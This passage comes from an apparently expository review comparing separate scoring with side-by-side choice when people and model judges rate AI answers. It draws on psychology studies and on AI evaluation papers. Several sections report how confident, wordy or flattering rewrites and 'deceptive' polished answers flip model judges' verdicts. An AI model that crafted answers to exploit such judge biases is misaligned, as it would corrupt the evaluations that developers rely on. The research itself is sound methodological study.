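In another experiment, some of the 360 students compared four tasks: reading 10 or 25 positive words, such as "love", or 10 or 25 negative ones, such as "hatred". They predicted that they would be happier after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.73 against 6.03), but students who actually read one of the lists were no happier after the longer one (6.27 against 6.69). The students who compared the tasks did predict the gap between 10 negative and 10 positive words almost exactly (2.03 points against a real gap of 2.07). Another group saw only one task and predicted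 their feelings without doing it. Their answers resembled those of the students who did it, so inexperience does not explain the error.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the 2004 experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021) and replicated the poem result. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed, so the other experiment presumably gave a less clear result.

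### Choosing for someone who will see only one option

In the experiment closest to an AI rater's work, Hsee and Zhang tested two packages on 243 students in China. One was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a personal success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students chose a package for themselves. Others chose for fellow students, knowing that those students would never hear of the alternative and that the goal was to make them as happy as possible. The rest received one package without choosing.

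In both groups of choosers, 65% picked writing about a failure with the larger chocolate. But among the students who had no choice, those who wrote about a success rated their experience 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, and those who wrote about a failure rated it −0.71. Students choosing for others had expected the larger chocolate to add 2.2 points of enjoyment, but it added nothing. They had also expected a gap of 2.7 points between the two writing tasks, and the actual gap was 4.5.

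Even when nobody makes a mistake, a majority can choose one option while average happiness favors the other. Suppose 65 people out of 100 like option A better by half a point, and the other 35 like option B better by 3 points. A wins the vote, but B's average score is about 0.7 points higher. Hsee and Zhang doubt that this explains their result, because the choosers were wrong specifically about the chocolate. The choosers probably weren't pursuing some other goal either, since 66% of another 33 students predicted that the failure and the larger chocolate would make people happier. Still, votes and average scores for AI outputs could disagree for this arithmetical reason, and a researcher would need to rule it out before attributing the disagreement to the side-by-side display.

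A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers is often choosing for a user who will see only one. If distinction bias applies here, the rater may strongly prefer an answer with five examples to one with four, although users would be equally happy with either.

Whether the rater would be wrong depends on the purpose of the judgment. Hsee and Zhang advise people to judge options the way they will later experience them, and so to compare dresses when buying one for a party, where guests will compare them too. They also recommend comparison when the goal isn't anyone's enjoyment, as when an admissions officer looks for the applicants with the most academic potential. Judging AI answers for accuracy or completeness resembles the admissions officer's task. A tenant may be satisfied with a checklist that leaves out repairs until the boiler breaks. The omission matters even though the tenant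 didn't notice it, so a rater who noticed it only by comparing two checklists was right to count it against the checklist.

### Differences that line up

Comparison draws more attention to some differences than to others. *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice* (Lindemann and Markman, 1996) illustrates this with a dog and a cat. Both animals make a noise, so barking and meowing are an alignable difference, meaning that each option has its own value on a shared dimension. The dog fetches and the cat does nothing comparable, so fetching is a nonalignable difference.

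In 1995, Markman and Medin found that people who explained their choices between video games mentioned more alignable than nonalignable differences. Lindemann and Markman tested whether this held even when the nonalignable differences were important. They gave 56 people pairs of descriptions of fictitious colleges and asked which college in each pair a younger sibling should apply to. Each pair had two alignable and two nonalignable differences. For example, both descriptions might cover housing (alignable), while only one mentioned the quality of teaching (nonalignable). Every statement was part of an alignable difference in some versions of the materials and a nonalignable difference in others, so the content of the statements cannot explain the results. Some participants typed a reason for each choice, and others thought aloud.

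| Average number of differences each person mentioned | Alignable, more important | Nonalignable, more important | Alignable, less important | Nonalignable, less important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In typed reasons | 1.72 | 0.91 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| While thinking aloud | 3.17 | 1.58 | 2.92 | 2.08 |

People more often mentioned less important differences that lined up than important ones that did not. One participant weighed one college's accessible professors against the other's range of programs and remarked that the two were really similar. The participant never mentioned that one description stressed good teaching and the other an excellent academic reputation, though Columbia University students considered both qualities among the most important.

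The experiment is a weaker test of importance than of alignment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the "less important" topics averaged between 2.73 and 3.60 and the "more important" ones between 3.75 and 4.40, so participants had only a small difference to respond to. The results are also based on what participants mentioned, which is not always what decided their choice.

Lindemann and Markman had another 60 people rate the statements themselves, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Those who saw a statement alone rated it 5.49 on average, and those who saw it next to its counterpart rated it 4.95. Comparison lowered ratings of bland statements (from 4.81 to 4.04) more than ratings of favorable ones (from 6.17 to 5.86). In a later analysis of 12 of the 16 pairs, the gap between favorable and bland statements was twice as large when people saw them together. But the researchers had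 picked those 12 because people who saw both statements rated them differently, which would tend to exaggerate the contrast. Across all 16 pairs, the increase in the gap was not statistically significant.

A decade later, psychologists still disagreed about whether alignable differences are more noticeable. Estes and Hasson challenged the claim, and Jameson, Gentner and colleagues responded in *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons* (2005). The advantage of alignable differences also depends on how alike the options seem. In *Use of Alignable and Nonalignable Attributes in Decision Making*, Xie, Mattila and Kerstetter asked 86 students to choose between two brands of popcorn, one better on the alignable attributes and the other better on the nonalignable ones. When the students read that different companies made the two brands, 51% preferred the brand with the alignable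 advantages and 29% preferred the other. When they read that one company made both, the figures were 24% and 51%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that people who see two very similar options look for anything that sets them apart, including features that only one of them has (nonalignable features). Their result with hotels was weaker. More of the 58 students preferred the hotel with better nonalignable features when the two hotels had 12 features in common than when they had 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

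People's use of nonalignable features also depends on their knowledge and effort. Zhang and Markman, whose work supplied the popcorn descriptions, found in 2001 that people who were more involved in a decision used these features more. Nam, Wang and Lee (2012), in *The Difference Between Differences*, found that experts sought out nonalignable features and relied on them more than on alignable ones when choosing a brand. Novices used nonalignable features more after the researchers raised their motivation or taught them about the product.

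All this makes it hard to predict how a good idea that appears in only one of two AI answers will affect a rater's choice. A hurried rater who knows little about the subject may overlook the idea because the other answer contains nothing to compare it with. But two answers to the same prompt, particularly from the same model, may be so similar that the extra idea could determine which one the rater prefers.

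### Features that cancel out

People choosing between two options can reasonably ignore the features both share, because those features cannot help them choose. Ignoring shared features becomes a problem when the same people are then asked how good the options are.

In *Cancellation and Focus*, Houston and Sherman (1995) had participants choose between two items, each with good and bad features, and then evaluate both. Some pairs shared their good features and differed in their bad ones, while other pairs shared their bad features and differed in their good ones. Participants evaluated items more favorably when the pair shared its bad features. We would expect this result if people disregarded the shared features and judged the items by the features that differed, which were good in these pairs and bad in the others.

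In a second experiment, this effect did not differ between people who saw the two items side by side and people who saw them one after the other. A rater who reads two AI answers in turn may therefore be just as likely to overlook a fault that both answers share as a rater who has both on screen.

Houston and Sherman found that displaying the items together did remove a different bias. People who saw the items in sequence gave extra weight to the distinctive features of the item they started the comparison from, which helped that item if the features were good and hurt it if they were bad. For AI ratings, that would be a reason to prefer a side-by-side display over a sequential one, although a side-by-side display would do nothing about the cancelled features.

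Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, applied the same reasoning to whole sets of products and proposed that changing a set's features can make the whole set look more or less attractive. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Hsee and Leclerc in which low-quality products became more desirable when people saw them together, while high-quality products became less desirable. The order within each pair stayed the same, so there was no preference reversal. If the same is true of AI outputs, two poor answers shown together would each score higher than they would alone.

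### Choosing and scoring with the same options in view

People can see two options together without comparing them closely, and the response scale affects how much they compare. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which all participants saw the same products displayed together. Some chose one product, while others rated how likely they were to buy each. The choosers favored cheaper, lower-quality products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while the raters favored more expensive, higher-quality ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Since both groups saw the same display, the response scale must have caused the reversal.

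Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, explain results like this by dividing attributes into two kinds. "Comparable" attributes, such as price, allow quick and precise comparisons, such as that the Goldstar costs $40 less. "Enriched" attributes, such as a brand name, are harder to compare but mean more on their own. People may have a clear impression of Panasonic but find it difficult to say how much better it is than Goldstar. Price gets more weight when people choose, because they have to compare the products. When they rate, they can consider one product at a time, even with the others in plain view, so they give more weight to the brand.

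In the CD changer experiment, telling people the range of an unfamiliar attribute removed a reversal. Nowlis and Simonson similarly told participants that microwave ovens cost between $99 and $299, but the reversal remained. Hsee and colleagues reply that most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, and that such a wide range may make a $40 difference look smaller. This explanation is plausible, though they offered it after the result was known. The result suggests that teaching raters what good and bad values look like will not necessarily make their scores agree with their choices.

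An older experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues also kept both options in view. One candidate for an engineering job scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked the one with the better technical score. Other people saw the same scores with one missing and filled in a value that would make the two candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied that they would have preferred the one with the better human relations score. To explain this result, Tversky and colleagues proposed the prominence principle, which says that the most important attribute, here technical skill, counts for more in a choice than in a matching task of this kind.

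The two explanations lead to different predictions about how people judge AI outputs. The number of steps in a set of instructions is easy to compare, while a warm or authoritative tone makes an impression by itself. On Nowlis and Simonson's account, raters who see two answers together should give more weight to the number of steps when they choose and more weight to tone when they score. On Tversky's account, choosing should favor the quality raters consider most important, probably accuracy for a medical question. The accounts agree when that quality is also easy to compare, but accuracy often isn't, because a rater may have to check both answers against other sources.

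When a project switches from scoring single answers to choosing between pairs, it changes both what raters see and how they record their judgments. If the raters then prefer different answers, the project's own data cannot show which change was responsible.

### Adding a third option

Raters who provide preference data are often shown more than two answers. Economists have traditionally assumed that adding an option should not change which of two others a person prefers. A shopper who prefers brand X to brand Y when those are the only brands on the shelf should still prefer X to Y when brand Z is added. Evidence from consumer research contradicts this assumption, as Simonson pointed out in earlier work on choice.

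The best-known exception is the attraction effect. Suppose shoppers are divided between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, good one. The shop then adds a third camera that costs slightly more than the good one and takes slightly worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys the new camera, but it makes the good one look like better value, so some shoppers who would have bought the basic camera buy the good one instead.

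The attraction effect may not extend to AI answers. According to *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), the effect seems more robust than it is because most demonstrations reduced the main products to a small grid of numbers. People may process such a grid much the same way whether it describes televisions or politicians, but respond differently to realistic products. Two pages of advice are not much like a grid of numbers, so when raters compare answers A and B, adding a third that is clearly worse than A may do little to make them choose A.

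In two of the studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option to the usual pairs changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation. Results from pairs therefore may not hold when a screen shows three or four answers.

In the poem experiment, students who saw four sales figures underrated the difference between no sales and 80. Hsee and Zhang suspect that such errors occur when two values are close together compared with the others shown. A rater who sees a useless answer, an adequate one and two excellent ones might likewise give the adequate answer too little credit for being usable.

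Effects of this kind would matter most for datasets in which raters pick the best of four answers and developers treat the pick as three preferences, one over each rejected answer. Treating it this way assumes that raters would have made the same choice if each pair had appeared alone.

### Predictions for AI outputs

Each prediction in this table compares a rater who scores one answer with a rater who sees two. The predictions come from studies of products, colleges, job candidates and imagined or staged experiences, and they still have to be tested against evidence from people who judged AI outputs.

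| Attribute | One answer in view | Two answers in view | Reason for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Little effect, unless the answer is strikingly short or long | A larger effect, for or against the longer answer | Distinction bias |
| Number of points covered | Little effect once the answer seems adequate | A larger effect in favor of the fuller answer | Distinction bias, and points that line up |
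| Tone | A strong effect | A weaker effect, especially when the rater chooses instead of scoring | Tone means something on its own |
| A unique insight | Credit if the rater sees its value | Less credit, unless the rater is an expert or the answers are otherwise alike | Nothing in the other answer lines up with it |
| A fault in both answers | A lower score if the rater notices it | No effect on the choice, and possibly scores that are too high | Shared features cancel |

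Length and coverage will be hard to separate, because an answer that makes more points is usually longer. An experimenter could pad an answer without adding information and test whether raters reward the padding more when they see the shorter version beside it. If padding helps just as much when raters see one answer at a time, distinction bias doesn't explain why they like long answers.

The prediction about tone assumes that raters form an impression of each answer separately. If two answers differ greatly in tone, raters might instead notice the contrast and reward the friendlier answer for its tone. Li and Hsee's work on justifiability suggests that tone would have a weaker effect, but only if raters believe it should not count.

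An insight that appears in only one answer is the least certain case, partly because of the materials used in the experiments. Participants read short descriptions in which each feature had its own sentence or line, so they could see at a glance which features matched. A rater comparing two long answers has to work out which passages correspond, and may not notice that an idea is missing from one of them.

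Testing the prediction about a fault in both answers requires scores as well as choices. If both contain the same false statement, the rater still has to choose one, and the choice does not reveal whether the rater missed the statement, forgave it, or ignored it because it favored neither answer. An experimenter would have to plant the error, collect scores from raters who saw one answer and from raters who saw both, and then ask the raters whether they had noticed it.

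## Ratings and choices collected on the same AI answers

Testing the predictions about length, tone and shared faults requires answers that people have judged in both formats. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of people score AI answers one at a time and another group choose between the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs.

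### Five hundred pairs in two formats

All the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that researchers at Stanford released in 2023. Bansal and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random, each with two answers to the same instruction. Most answers were about 50 words long. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored the 1,000 answers individually from 1 to 7. Thirteen other workers saw the answers in pairs and picked A, B or a third option labeled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Four workers judged each item. Both groups had the same guidance, which was to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and also use their own judgment.

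To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into preferences. An answer scored 5 beats one scored 4, and two answers scored 5 tie. They combined the judgments of three of the four workers on each item. The table regroups their results.

| How the scores and the choices compared | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favored the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both produced a tie | 13.3% |
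| The scores tied, but people chose a winner | 27.5% |
| The scores differed, but people chose "equal" | 17.5% |
| The scores favored one answer and the choices favored the other | 14.2% |

The two formats favored opposite answers much less often than the paper's headline figure of about 60% disagreement suggests. Three-quarters of the disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Reversals made up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

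Ties also mean different things in the two formats. Someone who picks "equal" has compared two answers and seen no difference in quality, whereas answers scored separately tie whenever their scores happen to match. That happens easily on a seven-point scale when about 80% of the scores are above 4. Elsewhere in the paper, Bansal and colleagues round the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did so here, an answer with scores of 4, 5 and 5 would tie with one that got 5, 5 and 6. The label "Use Sparingly" also discouraged people making choices from picking "equal". A different scale or label could have changed the 60% figure a good deal without changing anyone's opinion of the answers.

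The remaining agreement is weak. Unrelated scores and choices with the same overall numbers of ties and wins would still have matched on about 33% of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The study's tables show that scores and choices disagreed 59.4% of the time for people and 58% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that also judged answers in both formats. The introduction swaps the two figures, so anyone quoting the study should take them from the tables.

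A second slip matters more, because the paper's abstract and its worked example disagree about what raters valued. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when they compared two answers. In the example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about "PersonX" and "PersonY", using the word "peeling". One answer was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a rambling story about the two people sharing an orange. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one of them called the short question "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored the answers alone gave the short question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2. The story, which was the denser answer, therefore won the comparison despite its lower scores. Because of this conflict, the study gives no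 reliable evidence about which format rewards dense writing.

Neither answer in the example contained the required blank. One of the three people who compared the answers noticed this but decided on other grounds, and the other two did not mention it. People who scored each answer on its own did mark it down for the missing blank, along with other broken rules. We would expect this pattern from Houston and Sherman's work on cancelled features, but this is only one pair, and Bansal and colleagues chose it to illustrate an inconsistency.

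In another of their examples, two decent answers scored 6 and 7, but two of three people chose the lower-scoring one. The raters mostly explained why the answer they saw was good, while the people who chose explained how the answers differed. That fits Hsee and Zhang's account of comparison, although a one-point gap between different people's scores could easily be due to chance.

Both the display and the response scale differed between the two groups, so either could have caused the disagreements. Bansal and colleagues tried one procedure that separates these causes, in which raters saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The resulting preferences differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both procedures used the same scale, so the scale cannot explain this mismatch. But Bansal and colleagues do not say whether people or GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these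 scores, and they did not check how often separate scores would disagree with a second set of separate scores.

### How much of this is ordinary inconsistency

People judging the same pair of answers in the same format disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. Changing the format matters only if it adds to this disagreement.

Agreement between workers provides a partial benchmark. Bansal and colleagues compared the fourth worker's choice on each pair with the combined choice of the other three. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal", and agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the comparison between scores and choices gives 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%, so by this measure changing the format produced no more disagreement than changing the person.

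The benchmark is a little too low. A verdict combined from three people is steadier than one person's, so two combined verdicts should agree more often than a combined verdict and a single one. If format made no difference, agreement between scores and choices should probably have been somewhat higher than 63.1%. Format may therefore have an effect, but the data do not show how big it is.

A little arithmetic shows how far chance could go. Suppose raters in both formats consider the same answer better, but each format's verdict goes to the other answer 22% of the time because of inattention, mood or a misreading. The formats then clash whenever exactly one of them errs:

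2 × 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.34

This matches the share of reversals among pairs in which both formats produced a winner. That share can arise without any change in the weight given to each attribute.

Bansal and colleagues checked whether their result depended on which three workers they used. Across four random selections, the disagreement rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. But a rate can be stable even when chance errors cause every disagreement, just as the share of heads in 500 coin flips is fairly stable. It would be better to check whether the *same pairs* produced a disagreement each time.

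They also found that the answers in conflicting pairs were closer in quality. The average gap in scores was 1.28 points when scores and choices favored opposite answers, compared with 1.58 points when they favored the same one. *Compare without Despair* (2024) likewise found that people's choices are less consistent when two outputs are harder to tell apart. The closeness of the conflicting pairs fits both explanations, because careless errors should matter most when answers are close, and a small shift in the weight of an attribute would then be enough to change which answer is favored.

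*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people repeat a side-by-side choice. Ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged some of the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They preferred an answer again 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

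The 68% is close to the 66% of decided pairs on which Bansal and colleagues' scores and choices matched, but the repeat study counted a switch from a preference to "about the same" as a failure, while the 66% excludes ties. If we instead include every pair in which people chose a winner, as the repeat study did, the scores in Bansal and colleagues' study favored that winner only 40% of the time. That figure is too low because so many scores tie by coincidence, so a fair figure for comparison would fall somewhere between 40% and 66%.

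Several features of the repeat study also favored consistency. Participants were repeating their own judgments instead of matching those of strangers, they were judging answers to their own questions, and after three days some may have remembered what they chose. The researchers had also kept only the 15% of pairs with the most substantial differences, while Alpaca's answers had no such screening. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgments, which removes some of the noise. With only 75 comparisons from ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, even if every comparison were independent.

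If people judging well-separated answers to their own questions change their verdict about a third of the time, ordinary inconsistency could account for most, possibly nearly all, of the reversals among Alpaca's answers. The study is weak evidence that choosing and scoring lead people to different conclusions, though researchers often cite it for that. A stronger experiment would have the same people score the answers twice and choose between them twice. If scores and choices disagreed more than repeated scores or repeated choices did, the excess would come from the format.

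### What happens when only the style changes

If the format causes reversals, they should also tend to go in one direction. For example, if comparing answers changes how much tone counts, making one answer sound more confident should help it more in one format than in the other. Researchers have run this experiment on AI models acting as judges, so the evidence below is about models, not people.

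Scores and choices disagree for model judges too. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 42,000 pairs of Alpaca answers for Bansal and colleagues, and its scores and choices matched on 42% of them. The model could not declare a tie, but the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Its choice changed with the order for 47.1% of pairs. GPT-4 did better on a smaller sample, but its scores and choices still disagreed about half the time.

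In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took existing answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot test questions, and recorded which answer in each pair a model judge preferred. They then instructed another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more confident, wordier or more flattering style without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. They did this with both side-by-side choices and separate scores from 1 to 7, using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

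| Change to the losing answer | Flips when the judge chose between two answers | Flips when the judge scored each answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

All four judges showed the gap, and larger ones were no less prone to it. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters flipped in favor of confident answers 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

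The labels in the table are slightly imprecise. The instructions for the wordy version specified dense, expert-level language and advanced vocabulary, so the result does not isolate the effect of padding. The "sycophantic" version was meant to be exceptionally polite and supportive, which is milder than flattery. The experiment would also be easier to interpret with a neutral paraphrase as a control, because some verdicts might flip after any change in wording.

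In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that were equally good by design. They adapted 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as explaining how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs with certain keywords. A program confirmed that the answers obeyed every rule. The researchers then made a version of each answer with one of the three styles added and told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges that compared the two answers declared a tie only 2.4% to 7.3% of the time, depending on the model. When the same judges scored each answer alone, 84.6% to 93.2% of the pairs tied.

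Li and Hsee's work on justifiability would lead us to expect the opposite of these results. Flattery and a confident tone cannot justify a verdict about formatting, yet they influenced the model judges far more in comparisons than in ratings. The result for wordiness fits distinction bias better, but distinction bias is a theory about people, and a similar result in a language model may have a different cause.

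### Robust scores or coarse ones

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scores are more robust, but the scores could also be too coarse to register real changes in the answers. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 6, rewriting an answer will rarely change the ranking, whether the rewrite affects style or substance.

The test with equally good answers cannot settle this, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would have passed perfectly. The number of ties also needs some caution. Tripathi and colleagues average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Such averages are rarely identical, so they presumably counted ties after rounding.

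Their experiment with unequal answers is a better test. They wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules and paired each with an answer that broke none. When the style was unchanged, side-by-side comparisons and separate scores both usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the accuracy of the comparisons dropped sharply, most of all when that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of the separate scores hardly changed.

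At least for the two large models in this test, the scores reflected the broken formatting rule and were largely unaffected by the confident tone. But a formatting rule is unusually well suited to separate evaluation, because an answer either obeys it or doesn't. Differences of degree, such as whether an explanation is thorough or merely adequate, would be a harder test.

Tripathi and colleagues used their judges' verdicts on MT-Bench to rank the six models that had written the answers, once from comparisons and once from separate scores. They then made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive. Those models climbed considerably in the comparison-based ranking and moved less in the score-based one. However, that stability is not worth much if the score-based ranking was wrong to begin with, and one detail suggests it was. Its three lowest models included GPT-4, which was generally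 regarded as the strongest of the six.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested how accurately four OpenAI models judged answers from deceptive and ordinary pairs. Each deceptive pair contains an answer that follows the instruction and a more polished one that does not. The ordinary pairs come from MT-Bench and were not designed to mislead. The table shows the percentage of each model's verdicts that were correct, meaning that they matched a human judgment.

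| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored alone | Deceptive pairs, side by side | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Separate scoring is more accurate than comparison on every set of deceptive pairs and less accurate on every set of ordinary pairs. Its advantage on deceptive pairs is 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only about 2 points for GPT-4o, the best of the four models at spotting deception. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o is 17 points less accurate with separate scoring. A developer who used separate scoring with a judge like GPT-4o would therefore lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary answers for a little protection against deceptive ones. All four models are old by the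 standards of late 2026, and either gap could be quite different in current models.

Jeong and colleagues also asked judges to explain their side-by-side verdicts and read 100 explanations that led to the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. Because the judge gave the fault too little weight in these cases, Jeong and colleagues propose having the judge assess each answer before comparing them.

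Coarse scores probably explain part of the poor result on ordinary pairs. Jeong and colleagues used the judge's whole-number scores for these pairs, but used probability-weighted scores, which can take almost any value, for the deceptive pairs. Whole-number scores tie more often, and a tie is wrong whenever people preferred one of the answers.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same weakness in a test of 12 model judges. The judges nearly always gave preferred answers high scores, but they scored rejected answers only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score 50.1% of the time, and one weaker judge did so 16.9% of the time. Scores also varied when a judge rated the same answer ten times, with at least one in five differing from the judge's most common score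 for that answer.

Finer scores reduce the conflict between ratings and choices but do not remove it. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced a 5-point scale with a 100-point one and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. The share of pairs on which scores and choices conflicted fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. A coarse scale therefore accounts for roughly a third of Llama's conflicts and a fifth of GPT-4o's. Some of the remaining conflicts result from how Wang and colleagues define the term. They count a tie in only one format as a conflict, and fine-grained scores seldom tie, so a tied choice usually counts as one.

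Separate scores from model judges thus seem more robust but coarser than pairwise choices. They are reliable when one answer has a clear fault that its style might conceal, but they often don't show which of two sound answers is better. The low flip rate in Tripathi and colleagues' first experiment combines the two effects, and the figure alone doesn't show how much of it comes from robustness.

### Firm choices between nearly equal answers

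When a model judge picks a winner between two answers with almost the same score, the choice may reflect a real difference that the scores don't show, or it may be arbitrary. Repeating the judgment helps distinguish these cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models judged every pair 50 times, with the order of the answers randomized, and scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

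On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices on a question went against its own majority verdict, but the rate varied widely. On half the questions it was no more than about 6%, but each judge had eight questions on which it was above 20%. On one reasoning question it reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. The judges were more consistent on factual questions and role-play than on coding, writing and reasoning, but each category had only two to four questions, so these differences may be due to chance.

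The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can create a winner where there is no meaningful difference in quality. That may be true for the questions on which choices were unstable, but it is less convincing for the others, because a judge that picks the same answer 48 times out of 50, with the answers shown in random order, is responding to something in them.

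A judge's choice between two answers may reflect something other than their quality. GPT-4o mini favored answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan describes as a bias toward the answer in first position. But GPT-4o mini had also written every answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the model may have preferred its own style.

The tiny gaps in scores are weak evidence that the answers were equal. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, so the judges had little room to score the better one higher. Scores also varied when a judge scored the same answer again, and this noise made up 44.7% of the variation in scores. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, several times the gap between the answers. Scoring each answer once and comparing the results would often have given the wrong order.

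Repeating the comparisons and reducing randomness made the choices more consistent. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time, and a vote among 11 was needed to raise that to 95%. Turning off the randomness in how the models pick words cut the average rate of minority choices from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. But rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. A neutral rewrite of an answer might well flip some verdicts too, so part of the 35% that Tripathi and colleagues attribute to confidence, wordiness and flattery could come from the rewriting itself.

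Both judges came from the same company, and Yagubyan chose closely matched answers as a stress test. Pairs with an obvious winner should produce far fewer changes of verdict, but developers who compare successive versions of one model will often have pairs this close.

### Surface features and human raters

No published experiment appears to have varied the style of AI answers and also compared how people judge them separately and side by side. Tripathi and colleagues looked for earlier work of this kind and cite studies of style and studies of evaluation format, but none that combines the two.

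The best human evidence on style comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), in which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had a model write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to evaluate them and mark their errors. People preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted how often they thought an answer contained a factual error, so the bias affected them even when they were asked to find specific faults rather than give an overall impression. The study does not show whether seeing a second answer on the screen strengthens or weakens this bias.

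Existing data on answer length cover both ratings and choices but are not experimental. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the answers people chose and those they rejected had the same average length, 49.5 words, and higher-scoring answers were no longer than lower-scoring ones. Length apparently made no difference in either format. But the answers were so short that raters had little chance to be impressed or tired by their length, and Bansal and colleagues warn against concluding that people are indifferent to it.

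In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the answers came from much more capable models, length and layout did predict people's side-by-side choices. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 291 clear preferences. The two strongest predictors were the differences between the answers in number of headings and in length, ahead of whether the chatbot's personal assumptions about the user were justified. The result cannot show that comparison increased the influence of either feature, because nobody scored these answers alone and longer answers with more headings may have been better.

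Psychology research supports conflicting predictions about what an experiment would find. Li and Hsee's work implies that tone would count for less in a comparison than in a single rating. But Jeong and colleagues cite research from the 1970s in which people simplified complicated decisions by considering only a few features. Comparing two long answers takes more work than rating one, so an overloaded rater might choose whichever sounds more authoritative.

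An experiment could test this with three versions of each answer: the original, a neutral paraphrase and a confident rewrite with the same facts. Some raters would score a single version for accuracy from 1 to 7, and others would score the original and one of the other versions side by side on the same scale. In each format, subtracting the effect of the neutral paraphrase from that of the confident rewrite would leave the effect of confidence. Confidence should raise scores more when raters see one answer if Li and Hsee are right, but more when raters also see the original if people resemble the model judges.

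## Finding errors in one output and in several at once

A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a rater who doesn't know the right dose will probably miss the error. If a second answer gives a different dose, the rater learns that at least one answer is wrong and has a reason to look the dose up.

A second answer can also reveal an omission, as it did in the lease example. But if the answers give conflicting doses, the rater can't tell from the conflict alone which to believe. Comparison also doesn't expose a shared flaw, such as the same wrong dose in both answers, and the rater may even take their agreement as confirmation.

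### How much a comparison should help

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell one kind of thing from another. Suppose we can write a rater's suspicion of each answer as a number. This number averages 0 for sound answers and d′ for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. A larger d′ means the rater is better at telling faulty answers from sound ones, so d′ measures sensitivity.

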